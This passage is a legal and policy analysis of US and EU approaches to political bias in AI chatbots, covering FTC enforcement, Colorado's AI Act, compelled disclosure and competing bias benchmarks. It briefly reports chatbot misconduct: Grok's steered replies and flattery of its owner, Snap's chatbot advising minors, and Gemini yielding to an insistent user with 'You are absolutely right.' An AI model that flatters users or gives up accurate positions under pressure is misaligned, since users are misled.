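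Enforcement might be one-sided too. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF list several episodes involving Grok, including its "white genocide" replies and its extravagant praise of Elon Musk after an update. They say the FTC has never taken action against xAI. The "white genocide" replies fit the FTC's idea of steering fairly well, although xAI blamed them on an unauthorized change to the system prompt, which would not be a company's design choice.

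Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, used to be more doubtful about applying Section 5 to chatbots. When the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, he dissented and said its use of Section 5 was "in direct conflict" with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so he may have had reasons that do not apply to steering. But three states later alleged that Snap marketed the chatbot as safe while it gave minors advice about hiding alcohol and having sex with adults. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it involved a much clearer promise than any slogan about a thinking partner.

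### Whether accuracy has a neutral default

The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that no model answers accurately without its developer's intervention, although the FTC wrote as though one would. A model that has only been pre-trained repeats common errors, and developers make it more reliable with the same methods they would use to slant it.

ZwillGen illustrated the problem by asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT also chose Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. No test of accuracy can decide between Einstein and Ford. Flattery raises a similar problem. Models tend to agree with their users, so a developer that trains them not to is overriding what some users want in order to give them better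 answers.

Efforts to reduce bias can improve accuracy, although the FTC presents them as a threat to it. Early facial recognition systems worked well on white men and worse on women and people with darker skin. According to ZwillGen, better training data and deliberate adjustment fixed much of this disparity. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

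These are good reasons for the FTC to abandon "best output" as a standard. But a company can still lie about its aims, even when nobody knows what a perfectly neutral answer would be. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot treats candidates from both parties alike, but instructs it to leave out scandals involving one party. The FTC could prove the lie by comparing the advertisement with the instruction, without grading the chatbot's answers.

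### The best case for the Commission

The FTC has brought this kind of case before, against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer and against Workado for overstating how accurately its software detected AI-written text. Sayyed and the three free-speech groups approve of these cases, which concerned factual claims made to buyers. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to defend its proposal on the same ground, arguing that it targets misleading commercial statements and not editorial judgment.

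Buyers need some protection because they cannot see a model's hidden instructions, and many now ask chatbots for medical, legal and financial advice. The think tank FDD accepts in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is therefore a consumer-protection issue, although it considers the proposal incomplete.

The FTC's legal position would be strongest if it limited itself to claims it can check. Sayyed suggests asking whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources the company named or avoided data the company said it would not use. He would not treat the viewpoint of an essay or a piece of advice as true or false. ZwillGen similarly recommends *substantiation*, the existing rule that a company must have evidence for what it advertises. Under that rule, a company that called its model "politically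 unbiased" would have to show how it tested that claim.

Most of the comments support some version of this narrower policy. It would apply to few companies, because a developer can avoid it by making no claims about politics. TechFreedom (2026) notes that the FTC has generally avoided First Amendment problems by limiting itself to commercial speech. The agency would lose that advantage if it began judging what chatbots say about history.

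### The dispute over Colorado's AI Act

The FTC accuses Colorado of making developers change truthful answers for political reasons, and critics accuse the FTC of the same thing. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Trump's December order claims that the Act could "force AI models to produce false results". The FTC adds that a developer might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid liability for results that differ between groups, which would deceive its customers.

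Adjusting a model to reduce disparities between groups can, in principle, make it less accurate. If a lending model correctly predicts that one group will default more often, a lender that wants equal approval rates may have to accept less accurate predictions. In other cases, an adjustment makes the model more accurate. For example, a hiring model that marks women down because past managers rarely hired them probably predicts job performance poorly.

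xAI challenged the original law on constitutional grounds on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law made developers discriminate and so violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Three days later, the court barred Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the law until the state had finished writing its regulations and the court had ruled on the challenge. PPC Land's timeline says that the order also covers any law amending the original.

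Colorado's legislature replaced the law before the court decided whether it was constitutional. The state House approved the new version 57–6 on 9 May, and Inside Privacy (2026) gives the date of enactment as 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The new law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, and excludes AI not intended for such uses. Developers must supply documentation, and companies that use the systems must notify the people affected. The law also divides responsibility when a system's use breaks existing discrimination law, making a developer answerable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns" as the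 old one, but it is hard to see how these duties would make a general chatbot give false answers about history.

A state law that did require chatbots to adjust their answers about history for the sake of equity would have a serious First Amendment problem, as would a federal policy that required the same for the sake of neutrality. Sayyed points out that a developer can challenge such a state law under the First Amendment without help from the FTC.

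### Whether a policy statement can override state law

Federal law can displace, or *preempt*, a conflicting state law. The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state AI laws, so the FTC relies on an implied conflict. It says that a state law requiring an AI firm to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That is true, but the FTC has not identified such a law.

Courts find a conflict when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. Here a company can obey both by adjusting its model to comply with Colorado's law and telling its customers what it has done. The FTC itself accepts disclosure as a way to avoid deception. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* advises companies to consider whether their disclosures explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy.

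Courts also find a conflict when a state law is an obstacle to Congress's purposes. The FTC cites *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that Michigan could not require interstate gas pipelines to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over wholesale gas rates and the pipelines that carried the gas, but it has given the FTC no similar control over AI. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could argue that laws such as Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they pressure developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to explain to users. This seems a weak reason to displace a whole law when the FTC could require a clearer explanation. Ferguson may also have doubts, since he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

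Even with a better argument, the FTC would need more than a policy statement, which tells the public how an agency understands the law but does not bind courts, companies or states. The Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later used it against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit threw out the order against Comcast because statements of policy "are not delegations of regulatory authority". A court would interpret Section 5 for itself and give the FTC's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

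Sayyed says that if the FTC wants binding duties, it must use the slower rulemaking procedure Congress prescribed, with a proper record of evidence. The three free-speech groups doubt that even a formal rule could set a national standard for AI answers, because Congress never clearly gave the FTC that power. Trump's order seems to reflect this problem, since it separately calls for legislation to override state AI laws. The FTC can safely say that obeying a state law does not excuse a company that misleads its customers.

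### Three tests for compelled disclosure

The FTC would let companies avoid liability by disclosing their aims, and states may want to pass laws requiring similar disclosures. A federal vendor can agree to hand over documents as a term of sale, but a law that requires every developer to publish information compels speech.

The government's most useful precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this possibility. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about an advertiser's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. This test is much easier to satisfy than strict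 scrutiny.

The Supreme Court limited the reach of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 that the notice was probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a notice telling clients that a centre had no medical licence, because California had not shown a real problem that would justify the burden.

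The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer analogy to AI mandates. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The court held that these reports were not commercial speech, so *Zauderer* did not apply. A company that explains what it counts as extremism is giving an opinion on a contested political question. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules probably failed it. It suggested that a narrower law might require a company to disclose whether it moderates a category without having to define that category. The law's separate requirement to post terms of service survived.

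The wording of the FTC's disclaimer would therefore matter a lot. "This model has instructions not to take sides on abortion" is a fact about the product, while "This model puts ideology ahead of accuracy" is the government's opinion, and few companies would agree with it. The FTC has not said which kind it wants. Sayyed thinks the agency could avoid much of the constitutional problem by promising to accept accurate, factual descriptions in the company's own words.

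### Publishing system prompts

A law requiring developers to publish their system prompts would have a reasonable chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. The text already exists, so companies would not have to write anything new or take a position. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, who oppose the FTC's proposal, think such a law may be constitutional even if the prompt is itself protected speech. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Publishing the prompt would also give users direct evidence of steering, at least when the company steers the model through the prompt.

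A developer required to publish its system prompt would argue that the prompt is not an advertisement. If a court agreed that it is not commercial speech, *Zauderer* would not apply, and the state would have to justify the law under a stricter test. The state's best answer is that a system prompt, like a list of ingredients, describes a product on sale, in this case how it works. The developer could also object that publication reveals trade secrets or helps users evade safety rules. The legislature could reduce these harms by allowing companies to withhold security instructions.

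A law requiring companies to disclose only their "political" instructions could be harder to defend than one requiring them to publish the whole prompt. Only the narrower law would make each company decide which instructions were political, much as California made platforms define extremism. For example, if a prompt told the model to call climate change a scientific consensus, the company would have to either publish that instruction and concede that it was political, or omit it and treat it as plain fact.

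### A test chosen by the agency

Suppose a state requires developers to publish the results of a political-bias test chosen by a state agency. One developer's model scores 62 out of 100, which the agency classifies as "left-leaning".

The state would compare the bias score to a car's fuel-economy rating, which carmakers must display and which also comes from a government test. It is true that the model scored 62. But people agree on what a mile and a gallon are, while the bias test under this rule depends on the agency's judgment of what a balanced answer about immigration would look like. The developer would have to publish an assessment of its model's politics that it may consider wrong.

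A court would probably find that the rule goes beyond "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of a rule that made companies report that their products had not been found "conflict free" if their minerals might have financed war in central Africa. The court objected to making a company publicly condemn itself, even though the facts were about its own products. The free-speech groups also think current benchmarks are too unreliable for a mandate, but expect that some may eventually be good enough.

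The developer's case would be stronger still if the state punished low scores, because the test would then become a neutrality mandate. Even without a penalty, a developer might retrain its model to avoid an embarrassing label. The state could respond that the pressure came from customers rather than officials. That argument would be more convincing if the agency let developers choose among several recognised tests and publish the questions and scoring method alongside the result.

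Two options are safer. The agency could buy access to the model like any other customer, run the test itself and publish the score under its own name, which would be government speech. Or the state could require evidence only from companies that advertise their models as politically neutral. A developer could then avoid the requirement by dropping the claim.

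## Whether neutrality can be defined and measured well enough to enforce

A model's bias score depends on the test used, and the main tests give conflicting results about which models are biased. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for balance in one comparison of leading chatbots and last in another. A developer could cite these conflicts in court, because a rule that officials cannot apply consistently may be unconstitutionally vague.

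### The vagueness test

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from punishing people under rules they could not have understood, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same principle to the states. A rule is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its lack of standards invites discriminatory enforcement. Chief Judge Albert Diaz applied both parts of this test to Trump's diversity orders in the opinion attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

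The test is decades old, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to television indecency in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had mainly penalised broadcasters for repeated swearing. It then began to treat a single swear word or a moment of nudity as a violation, and applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already shown. The Court ruled for the networks because the FCC had not given them fair notice. The FCC had not fined Fox, but according to MTSU's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations*, Justice Anthony Kennedy said a company should not have to depend on an agency's mercy. *Supreme Court Issues Narrow Decision in Favor of Broadcasters on Broadcast Indecency* explains that clarity matters even more in rules about speech, because speakers who are unsure what is legal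 may say less than the law allows. An agency that changed its bias test and then punished a developer for answers its model gave under the old one would make the same mistake as the FCC.

In a similar case, *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down 7–2 a Minnesota ban on voters wearing political badges or other "political insignia" at polling places, because officials had no workable standard for what was political. The state's lawyer had told the Court that a shirt with the text of the Second Amendment could be banned, but one with the text of the First would be allowed. The Court accepted that a state may keep campaign material out of polling places. It relied on the First Amendment rather than the vagueness doctrine, but its concern about officials' discretion was much the same as in vagueness cases.

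*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* established that the government can be vaguer when it is spending money. Diaz's opinion helps explain why. Losing a grant is less serious than a fine or a prison sentence, so an unclear funding rule probably deters less speech. A strict rule against vagueness would also threaten every programme that rewards something subjective, such as "excellence".

Diaz was reviewing an order to officials, but a contract clause binds the vendor directly. During the comment period on the GSA's clause, a coalition of contractors said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will reported. The trade association BSA called the proposed standards vague and noted that LLMs produce probabilistic answers, according to 商傳媒. These are good reasons to negotiate a clearer clause but weaker grounds for a constitutional claim, because a vendor,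 unlike a company bound by a statute, can settle with the agency what "neutral" means before it signs.

### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a user asks, "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" A model could give a neutral answer in at least five senses.

| Definition of neutrality | What the model does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Declines to discuss the question | The user learns nothing |
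| Giving both sides | Presents the risk of executing innocent people, then justice for victims | Someone must choose which arguments to include |
| Matching expert consensus | Reports what research has found about deterrence and wrongful convictions | Experts cannot settle whether the punishment is just |
| Matching the public's midpoint | Leans towards keeping the death penalty | The right answer changes with public opinion |
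| Answering mirrored prompts alike | Writes equally good essays for and against when asked for each | It does not tell the model how to answer the original question |

Most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup figures cited in the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), so the midpoint answer leans towards keeping it. A model that gave both sides equal space would therefore be to the left of the public on this question.

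In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no definition of neutrality fully succeeds, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They also doubt that anyone could verify perfect neutrality, because nobody can be sure of a developer's intentions or predict all the effects of an answer. They recommend eight approximations instead. Four apply to single answers: refusing, avoiding the question by giving related facts, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, and the eighth is a market with many models that have different political leanings.

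Some of these approximations contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues define *uniform neutrality* as giving roughly the same answer to a prompt regardless of what the model knows about the user, such as whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state. Under *reflective neutrality*, each user gets a model that shares their leanings. A chatbot that argues for gun control to a Democrat and against it to a Republican satisfies the second definition and violates the first. If a statute requires only that a model be "neutral", a developer can't tell which definition it has to satisfy.

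A balanced answer can also be a mistake. Fisher and colleagues asked four models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time. Hall (2025) recalls a worse example in *AI's Political Architecture*. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and it left each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed this.

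The natural compromise is to follow the evidence on questions of fact and give both sides on questions of value, but some questions are hard to classify. "Does immigration lower wages?" sounds factual, but the answer depends on which workers and what period the user has in mind. Fisher and colleagues said their own choices about which questions called for balance were subjective.

### How slanted the answers seem to readers

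Early researchers gave models the same political quizzes that people take online. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with such quizzes. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) gave the Political Compass quiz to eight open models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages, varying such things as the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options across 300 configurations. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected their scores. An official could therefore change a model's score by changing how the quiz is given.

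The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. They perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, and the second most in xAI's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that people perceived a left-leaning slant in OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics.

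Partisanship explains only part of the perceived slant. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies. When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

This method suits a company that wants customers to trust its chatbot. It is less suitable for enforcing a law, because perceptions can be wrong. Hall told Harrison that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral. A model's score could also change if public opinion changed, and the developer would have to commission a survey to learn its score. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on groups being "annoying" to passers-by on the pavement, because what annoys some people does not annoy others. A law against answers that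 strike people as slanted would have a similar defect, though an agency could reduce it by setting the questions, the sample and the passing score in advance.

Schaul used more than two dozen of the same study's questions in June 2026, but limited each answer to 30 words and classified the arguments by hand. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

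The word limit probably affected the results. Anthropic told Schaul that Claude usually has more room for context when it discusses politics, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings. However, Schaul asked each model each question five times and found the results fairly stable. The short answers at least show which arguments a model puts first when it has little space.

### How companies test their own models

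OpenAI and Anthropic published bias tests of their own in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each running from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another OpenAI model graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
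- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the newer GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score of zero, so they would not meet a law that required one.

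OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by Forum AI in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or sources in 90 per cent of their answers about elections. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI's covers all uses of ChatGPT, most of which are not about politics, while Forum AI's covers only elections and counts factual errors and poor sources as well as bias. A company and its critics could therefore each quote an accurate number to a judge and leave very different impressions.

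Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 topics. For each pair, testers ask a model to argue for a Democratic policy and then for the competing Republican one, and a grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 per cent, Anthropic's two models in 95 and 94 per cent, GPT-5 in 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 per cent.

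Grok's result differs from how the public saw it. Hall reports that when he, Westwood and Grimmer repeated their survey with models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. The two results can both be right, because a model may write equally well for either party on request and still give left-leaning answers when a user asks for its opinion.

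Both companies used AI models as graders, and Hall objects that a biased model may not detect its own bias. He also found that AI grades often differ from the public's judgments. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 per cent of far-left articles and only 2.0 per cent of far-right ones. An agency that used such a model as its grader might find left-wing bias in a balanced answer.

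Human graders are not obviously better than AI graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of cases when they applied the same instructions, while people doing a similar task agreed on 85 per cent. The AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one politely avoided the request or when one side got the more persuasive essay, while Claude failed those pairs. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it.

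### The same models in a different order

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that mirrored prompts can miss. They gave models matching requests about each of 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. One grader checked whether each answer was helpful, and another checked whether the tone and framing were the same for both subjects. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. The researchers need both scores because a model can keep its tone consistent by hedging every answer, and can score well on helpfulness by agreeing with whatever each prompt suggests.

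Vetto, a company that designs AI evaluations, instead tested how chatbots respond when users with strong political views press them to agree. Another AI model played the users in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Four AI judges then marked the transcripts against up to 11 criteria, such as whether the chatbot kept its original position. All four agreed on only 55 to 66 per cent of the verdicts.

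These tests rank the same models very differently. In every column with percentages alone, a higher score is better.

| Model | Anthropic's mirrored prompts, as run by Phan and colleagues | Consistent tone, Phan and colleagues | Long conversations, Vetto | 30-word answers, Schaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 30% | 93% both sides |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 34% | 80% left only |
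| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | Not tested | 70% left only |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 72% | No figure |

Grok 4.3 has the lowest score of the four on mirrored prompts and the highest in long conversations. Gemini shows the reverse pattern, opening with a balanced answer but tending to give in when a user keeps pushing. In one of Vetto's conversations, Gemini began by saying that nobody agrees on whether the economy was better under Biden or Trump, and ended by telling an insistent Democrat, "You are absolutely right."

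The disagreement is only partial. Gemini and GPT-5.5 are close on three of the four tests, and both mirrored-prompt measures rank the four models in the same order. Researchers can therefore measure particular kinds of bias reasonably well, but they have not shown that these form a single quality that lawmakers could call neutrality.

### One model with two results

Suppose an agency requires a "politically neutral" model and is choosing between two tests. The first uses 1,000 mirrored pairs of prompts, and a model passes if it treats both prompts alike in at least 85 per cent of the pairs. The second asks 30 political questions directly and has a sample of Americans rate each answer from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a model passes if its average rating is within 0.10 of zero.

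A vendor's model treats 900 of the 1,000 pairs alike, so it scores 90 per cent and passes the first test. On the second, people rate 24 of its answers at −0.25 and the other six at 0. The average is (24 × −0.25 + 6 × 0) ÷ 30 = −0.20, so the model fails. It writes good essays both for and against the death penalty on request, but answers yes when asked whether to abolish it. GPT-5.5 similarly scored 90 per cent on mirrored prompts but gave mostly left-leaning answers to Schaul's direct questions.

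The vendor's model could also fail the first test under a different grader. If a second grader agreed with the first on 92 per cent of the pairs, as Anthropic's two AI graders did, they would disagree on 80. If the first grader had passed all 80, the second would give the model 82 per cent and fail it. At the 85 per cent agreement Anthropic found among people, the score could fall as low as 75. These are worst cases, since some disagreements would normally cancel out. But the margin of error from sampling 1,000 pairs is only about two percentage points, so the choice of grader could easily matter more than the choice of prompts.

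### A named test or an open standard

A state would have trouble defending a law that required every developer's AI models to be "politically neutral" without defining the term. A developer could show that researchers acting in good faith disagree about which models qualify, and that an official who disliked a company could pick a test that its model fails. The developer of a chatbot that tells everyone to vote for one candidate would have a weak vagueness claim, because that chatbot is clearly not neutral. But such clear cases support only a narrow ban on that behaviour, not a general duty to be neutral, and even the narrow ban would have to survive First Amendment scrutiny.

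The state could instead require a score of at least 85 per cent on a particular version of a published test, with a named grader and the model's default settings. This would solve most of the vagueness problem, because a developer could run the test before releasing its model. It would not remove the First Amendment objection to a content-based law, and a high score might be weak evidence of neutrality. Phan and colleagues trained a small model to score 98 per cent on Anthropic's test with roughly 1,000 prompts. The same model scored only 61.5 per cent for consistent tone, up from 20.9 per cent, which shows that a model can score almost perfectly on one test and still show considerable bias on another.

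An agency buying a model has more freedom, and an open-ended standard would probably survive a facial challenge under *Finley*. The federal rules are open-ended. As *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes, they do not clearly require agencies to test a model's performance, and the GSA can keep its own benchmarks secret.

The agency would face difficulty when it rejected a particular model. The vendor could run the published tests on its own model and on the one the agency kept. If the agency had dropped GPT-5.5 for bias and kept Grok 4.3, the vendor would point out that GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent on mirrored prompts and Grok scored 53. The agency could answer with Vetto's test, on which Grok scored 72 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 34. That answer would be much more convincing if the agency had chosen the test before it saw the results.

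## How European law treats political bias in AI

The EU's AI Act does not require models to be politically neutral. A company may sell an openly left-wing or right-wing chatbot in all 27 member states. The Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, address harm that a chatbot might do, including to elections. A European state that wanted to impose neutrality would have more legal freedom to do so than an American one, because the European Court of Human Rights has upheld a duty of political balance on a private television channel. How much of that freedom extends to AI is doubtful.

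### Bias and manipulation in the AI Act

The AI Act has several rules about bias, which protect people from unfair treatment but do not regulate the opinions an AI system expresses. Article 10 requires developers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to look for and correct biases in their data that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination. The rule might cover a hiring tool that marked down members of one political party, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on political opinion, but it would not cover a chatbot that praises a wealth tax.

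A developer may need data about people's politics to find political discrimination, and EU privacy law treats that data as sensitive. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and now lets more developers use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act comes closer to covering political persuasion. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. A regulator has to show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that this caused or was likely to cause significant harm. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover,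 whichever is higher.

Ordinary political slant would seldom meet this test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and someone who reads a one-sided answer about immigration can still reject it or ask for the other side. A regulator would also have to argue that voting for a lawful party was a significant harm. The ban better fits a chatbot built to tell one party's supporters the wrong polling day. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give little help with such cases, and European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticizes them for lacking concrete examples about elections.

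### Chatbots that influence votes

Point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if their developers intend them to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that schedules rallies. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and test for accuracy. The Omnibus postponed these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

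These rules don't require a political chatbot to be neutral. A party can offer voters a chatbot that argues for its own candidates, as long as the developer meets the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describes political influence as a legitimate part of elections.

Those draft guidelines, published in May, also contain the nearest thing to a neutrality rule in EU law. A general-purpose chatbot stays out of the high-risk category if it has sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. The Commission's two examples are a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice and one that provides "only neutral, factual, and informational content about elections", such as voting times, registration rules and links to parties' websites. A developer that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore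 has a good reason to make its chatbot neutral or silent about elections. But the chatbot could still give left-leaning answers about rent control, for example, without affecting its classification.

The draft is less clear about chatbots without such safeguards. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* interprets the draft as treating them like voter advice applications, which match users' views with parties and which the Commission considers high-risk. The group welcomes this treatment but wants the Commission to state it explicitly.

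That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which requires that a system be aimed at influencing votes and "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A company that sells a chatbot for writing emails and code does not intend to influence an election just because it has not blocked questions about political parties. Commission guidelines do not bind courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that a missing safeguard is not enough. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

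### Duties on the largest models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess and reduce the model's EU-level risks, including foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. *Caught between grand ambitions and small print* quotes a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble that mentions "negative effects on democratic processes". A regulator could argue that a model used by most of a country's voters poses such a risk if it favours one party.

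The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties published in July 2025, makes this argument harder. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, for example across a large population. A mild political lean that a model absorbed from its training text is not strategic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, although refusing does not release a company from Article 55.

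The Omnibus did not delay these duties. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The DSA imposes the most direct duty concerning political effects. Under Article 34, the largest platforms and search engines must assess each year whether their services harm "civic discourse and electoral processes", among other things. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find. They must also consider freedom of expression and media pluralism, which a company would harm if it deleted all political content to protect elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

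These duties now cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported that the EU was still working out how its existing rules apply to AI.

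ChatGPT is an unusual search engine because it writes answers instead of listing links. Before ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should treat it as a search engine based on its function. OpenAI's reported average of 120.4 million monthly EU users was for ChatGPT's search feature, which leaves some doubt about whether the designation covers answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. If a user asks whether a wealth tax is fair, the model may reply from its training alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

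Even if the duties cover every answer, they require OpenAI to reduce risks, not to achieve neutrality. OpenAI might decide that invented polling dates endanger an election more than a slight political lean does, and the Commission would then have to show that this assessment was inadequate.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
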